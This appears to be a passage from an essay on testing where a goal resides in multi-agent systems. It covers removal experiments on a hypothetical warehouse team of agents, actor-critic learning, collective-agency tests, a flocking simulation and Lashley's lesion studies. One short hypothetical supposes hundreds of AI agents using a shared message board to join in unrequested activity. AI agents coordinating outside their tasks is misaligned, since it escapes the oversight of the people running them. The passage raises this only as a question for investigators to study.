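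Removing the worker who prefers 40 leaves only a small difference between pooling and relaying, with stocks that settle at 52.5 and 53.3. If the settled stock varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 units, the investigator would need about 185 runs of each team for that gap to equal two standard errors. Removing the worker who prefers 45 as well widens the gap to 55 against 57.5, which reduces the requirement to 21 runs of each team. But removing the workers who prefer 40 and 60 leaves both teams at exactly 50. Anyone who plans to remove pairs should therefore find out what the members prefer first, and choose pairs whose preferences are both above 50 or both below it.

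Removing one worker can also make a persistence score misleading. Without the worker who prefers 40, the relay team settles at 53.3, just outside the band that counts as a return. Most of its trials would therefore count as failures, even though the team still corrects breakages and surpluses.

### A pair that pursues what neither part is after

An actor-critic system in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, is similar to the warehouse with complaints and storage fees. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that neither part is maximizing the reward, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

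In their example there are two actions, each of which leads to one of two states. Once the critic has learned to predict well, its rating of an action is

rating = r₀ × (1 − s) + r₁ × s

where s is the probability that the action leads to state 1, and r₀ and r₁ are the chances of a reward in states 0 and 1. Suppose action A leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.8, and the chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. (These numbers are invented.) The critic rates A at 0.26 and B at 0.74, so the actor chooses B. If someone swaps the rewards, the critic relearns, the ratings trade places and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same two choices.

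If the critic is deleted, the actor has no ratings to follow, and if the actor is deleted, no member can act, so lesion inference would place the goal in each of them in turn. Freezing the critic at its old ratings and then swapping the rewards is more informative. The actor keeps choosing B, now the worse action, because it was following the ratings rather than the rewards.

Jørgensen and colleagues use this case to work out when a group counts as one agent. Their test compares a detailed causal model, which contains every member, with a simple one, which contains a single agent with a goal. A translation maps each outcome in the detailed model to an outcome in the simple one, and does the same for interventions. The simple model passes if making an intervention in the detailed model and its translation in the simple model leads to matching outcomes. This must hold for every intervention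 the translation covers, including the case where nobody intervenes. The researchers prove that the simple model of the actor-critic system passes, with the reward as the single agent's goal.

A removal test can count against the simple model only if the translation covers the removal. In the actor-critic case, the translation covers changes to the rewards, the effects of actions and the choice of action. It doesn't cover deleting the critic, because the simple model has no critic. So if the system collapses when the critic is deleted, that is no evidence against describing the intact pair as one agent that wants reward. The same is true of a warehouse team that loses its orchestrator.

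Not every group passes the test, because the single agent must also behave differently in at least some circumstances. This excludes agents that are supposedly content with everything. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members never change their policies can't meet this requirement. A warehouse run on one fixed ordering rule could return to 50 every time and still fail if the rule would stay the same after the supplier began delivering only half of each order.

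A group isn't necessarily a collective agent even if every member has the same goal. In another of their examples, two agents share a payoff of 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and nothing if they differ. If both have settled on 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1, so by this standard of rationality the pair doesn't behave as one agent, even though both members want the same thing. Giving every member a copy of the target therefore makes a team hard to stop by removing members, but doesn't make it a collective agent.

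A larger group can pass to a greater or lesser degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each chose a level of pollution. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution but disliked the world total. The researchers then altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate each alteration into a change in the preferences of a country treated as one agent. They tested the resulting predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the pre-intervention pollution levels.

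| How each country decides | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens report their preferences, and payments reward honesty (the VCG mechanism) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result is mostly a check on the method, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a formula of the same form as the one the researchers assumed for a country. Median voting doesn't guarantee a formula of that form, so its 88.6 percent is more interesting. A thousand people with different preferences can be predicted quite well by treating them as five agents, even though none of them sets the outcome alone.

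Countries with random dictators fit the one-agent description poorly, even though one person has complete control each time, because that person keeps changing and the dictators' preferences differ. A country with a permanent dictator would fit well, since a citizen's preferences also have the assumed form. The same problem could arise in a team of language-model agents whose effective leader changes from run to run, and deletion would then point to a different member each time. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to such teams but haven't done so.

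### A leader that depends on its followers

*Emergence and Collapse of Leader–Follower Flocks through Phantom Targets* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, November 2026) describes a simulated flock in which control also moves around. Three identical agents, with no assigned leader or destination, move across an endless plane. Each predicts where the other two will be next and heads for the midpoint between the two predicted positions.

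Occasionally an agent nearly stops correcting its estimate of one partner's position. The estimate keeps moving in a straight line, away from the real partner, and becomes what the researchers call a phantom target. The agent follows it, the other two follow the agent, and a flock forms. The researchers identified leaders by position at the front, by steadiness of heading, and by who started the flock. The leader was the same by all three measures in 79 percent of the flocks they could assess, and each of the three agents led about a third of the time. To an observer, the group would seem to be heading steadily for a destination, but the leader is following its own mistaken estimate of where a partner is.

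To find out what keeps the leader going, Shinohara and colleagues copied the whole system partway through 1,159 such episodes and changed only the followers' behaviour or only the leader's. The leader took a median of 60 steps to turn back in the unaltered copies, but 21 when the followers stopped where they were. The median ratio of the leader's time in each altered copy to its time in the matching unaltered copy was 0.42, and it turned back sooner in 92 percent of cases. When they instead forced the leader to keep going straight, the other two followed it almost indefinitely.

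This happens because the movement rule makes an agent's pull on the leader grow with its distance from the leader. A phantom 40 units ahead pulls much harder than a follower 8 units behind. If the follower stops, it falls further behind, and the two pulls cancel once it is 40 units back.

This is a rather thin kind of mutual support, because the leader only needed followers that stayed reasonably close, whether or not they were following. In another set of copies, the followers kept moving straight ahead without responding to the leader, and the leader's turning time hardly changed (a ratio of 1.00). The researchers also stopped the followers rather than deleting them. A stopped follower still pulls the leader back, so under the same rule the leader would probably have kept going for longer if the followers had been deleted. Likewise, in a team of agents, a worker that stays in the conversation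 but refuses to act may affect the leader quite differently from a worker that has gone.

In the warehouse, a test that removes workers should also track what the orchestrator does. If it keeps issuing sensible orders that nobody carries out, the team has lost its ability to act on the target. If it stops asking for stock, or settles for less, its pursuit of the target depended on the workers.

In a much larger group, it may be unclear whether anyone was leading. Suppose hundreds of agents working on the same task find a message board they can all write to, and many of them join in something nobody asked them to do. A complete log would show who posted first and who joined later, but not whether the later agents would have acted without the early ones. Each agent may have had its own copy of the motive from the start, or most may have picked it up from the board or from a few early posters.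 To find out which, someone would have to rerun the episode in a sealed environment without the early posters, and again without the board.

### Gradual decline

The most often cited sign of a distributed function is that it fades gradually as parts are removed, whereas a function with one location would vanish all at once. The idea owes much to Karl Lashley, who proposed two principles. The first, *mass action*, is that the loss depends on how much tissue is removed. The second, *equipotentiality*, is that it doesn't matter which tissue is removed, because, as *From Action to Cognition* puts it, the intact cortex can take over any function from an injured region.

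The best evidence for the curve itself is in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933), for which Lashley and Wiley trained 127 rats with cortical damage and 60 healthy ones. Earlier and smaller studies had hinted at a threshold, with little harm until a lesion passed 15 or 20 percent of the cortex, but Lashley and Wiley found none. These are the average errors on a maze with eight blind alleys, excluding each rat's first run.

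| Cortex destroyed | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |

They fitted the curve

errors = 38.39 × e^(0.0698 × L)

where L is the percentage of the cortex destroyed. On this curve, every additional ten percentage points of damage doubles the errors.

The evidence on location was weaker. Rats with damage mostly in the motor, touch or visual areas made practically the same number of errors on average (154, 173 and 157), but those with damage of the same size in the auditory area made only 92. Lashley and Wiley called their data inconclusive on whether all parts of the cortex are exactly equivalent.

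The psychologist Walter Hunter had already objected that the curve could arise without equivalent parts. A rat in a maze can use sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. If each of these depends on a separate brain area, a larger lesion will on average damage more of those areas, and performance will fall gradually even though every contribution has a definite location.

Suppose the cortex has ten areas, each supplying a different kind of cue, and losing any one cue doubles the errors. A rat that has lost three areas then makes eight times as many errors as a healthy rat. The curve Lashley and Wiley fitted to real animals also gives a factor of about eight for a 30 percent lesion. A cortex in which each area has its own function thus produces the same curve as one in which function is spread across all areas.

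Lashley answered that the cortical areas must do more than handle sensory cues, because depriving rats of a sense hurt their maze learning much less than destroying the matching area did. This is a good reply, but each area might still make some other local contribution. Lashley and Wiley accepted that different rats might rely on different areas in this way, though they knew of no direct evidence for it. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, some of Lashley's successors thought that the original theory oversimplified the problem, because even elementary maze learning involves much more than single sensory links. In notes quoted in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, Lashley himself called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing". The more separate abilities a task needs, the more easily local losses will add up to a smooth curve.

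The curve is also smooth only on average. Two rats had each lost about 23 percent of the cortex, but one made 695 errors on the common maze and the other made 89. Lashley and Wiley found many such pairs, and neither the location nor the depth of the damage explained the difference in errors.

Averages are even more misleading for small teams of agents. Suppose the investigator removes members of the five-agent warehouse at random, has programs take over their jobs, and averages over all possible choices of which members to remove. The table shows the share of teams that return to between 47 and 53, assuming that a working team always returns to its target.

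| Members removed | One member holds the target | Two members produce it together | Every member has a copy | The team pools its preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The steadiest decline comes from the team whose goal is entirely in one member. Removing one agent at random hits that member a fifth of the time, removing two hits it two-fifths of the time, and so on, so the decline is a straight line. The team with a copy of the goal in every member, which fits the word "distributed" better, doesn't decline at all. The pooling team declines only because of the scoring. Each reduced version still returns to its own average, but with fewer members that average is more likely to fall outside the band.

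So a gradual decline in the average is almost worthless as evidence of a distributed goal. The separate results for each reduced team are much better evidence. In the team with a single holder, each reduced team either works or fails, depending on whether the holder is present. If instead every reduced team loses a little persistence whichever agents are removed, the members do share something. It may still not be the goal, since a smaller team may just be too slow for the ten-day limit.

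### Whether there is a goal to find

These tests all assume that the team has a goal in some form. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, attempts to measure it show how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model might fit just as well.

Their main argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse in a maze heads for some cheese. It might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. Someone can always make the description more exact by adding another condition, and the mouse's behaviour so far will usually fit both versions.

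They also argue that the formal models break down when agents influence one another. When a second mouse is in the maze, what each mouse should do depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects. To make the calculation manageable, a researcher has to assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, which decides part of the answer in advance.

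They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is the weakest part of their case. It shows only that those classifiers failed on raw weights, and the grid-navigation study described earlier did find information about an agent's goal in its model's internal activity.

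The point about description is harder to answer, and it applies to the warehouse. "Keep the stock at 50" and "keep five days' supply" are the same policy as long as customers buy ten units a day. Both fit the team's past behavior equally well, and no number of broken pallets would show which goal the team has. But if demand doubles, a team with the first goal will keep the stock at 50, and a team with the second will raise it to 100.

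The four warehouse teams are another example. Before anyone intervenes, "the orchestrator wants 50" and "the team averages its members' wishes" explain the steady stock equally well. Once the investigator changes the orchestrator's number, the first description predicts a stock of 100 and the second predicts 60. So even if a goal is a feature of a description, an experiment can show that one of these descriptions is wrong.

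Rajcic and Søgaard allow for this, since they don't reject all measurement. They recommend studying agents in realistic simulations, including features such as persistence and the effects of causal interventions, without assuming any mental states. Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated countries show that mutual influence, as with the two mice, need not make the problem hopeless, at least when 1,000 citizens all have preferences of one simple mathematical form. Language-model agents don't fit such a simple form, so a model of them will contain more assumptions.

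Part of the objection still holds, because the results can settle only so much. The investigator chooses which outcome to score, which descriptions to compare and which changes to try, and a description nobody thought of may predict better than any of those compared. If two descriptions predict the same result for every change anyone can make, no removal or replacement will give evidence for one over the other.
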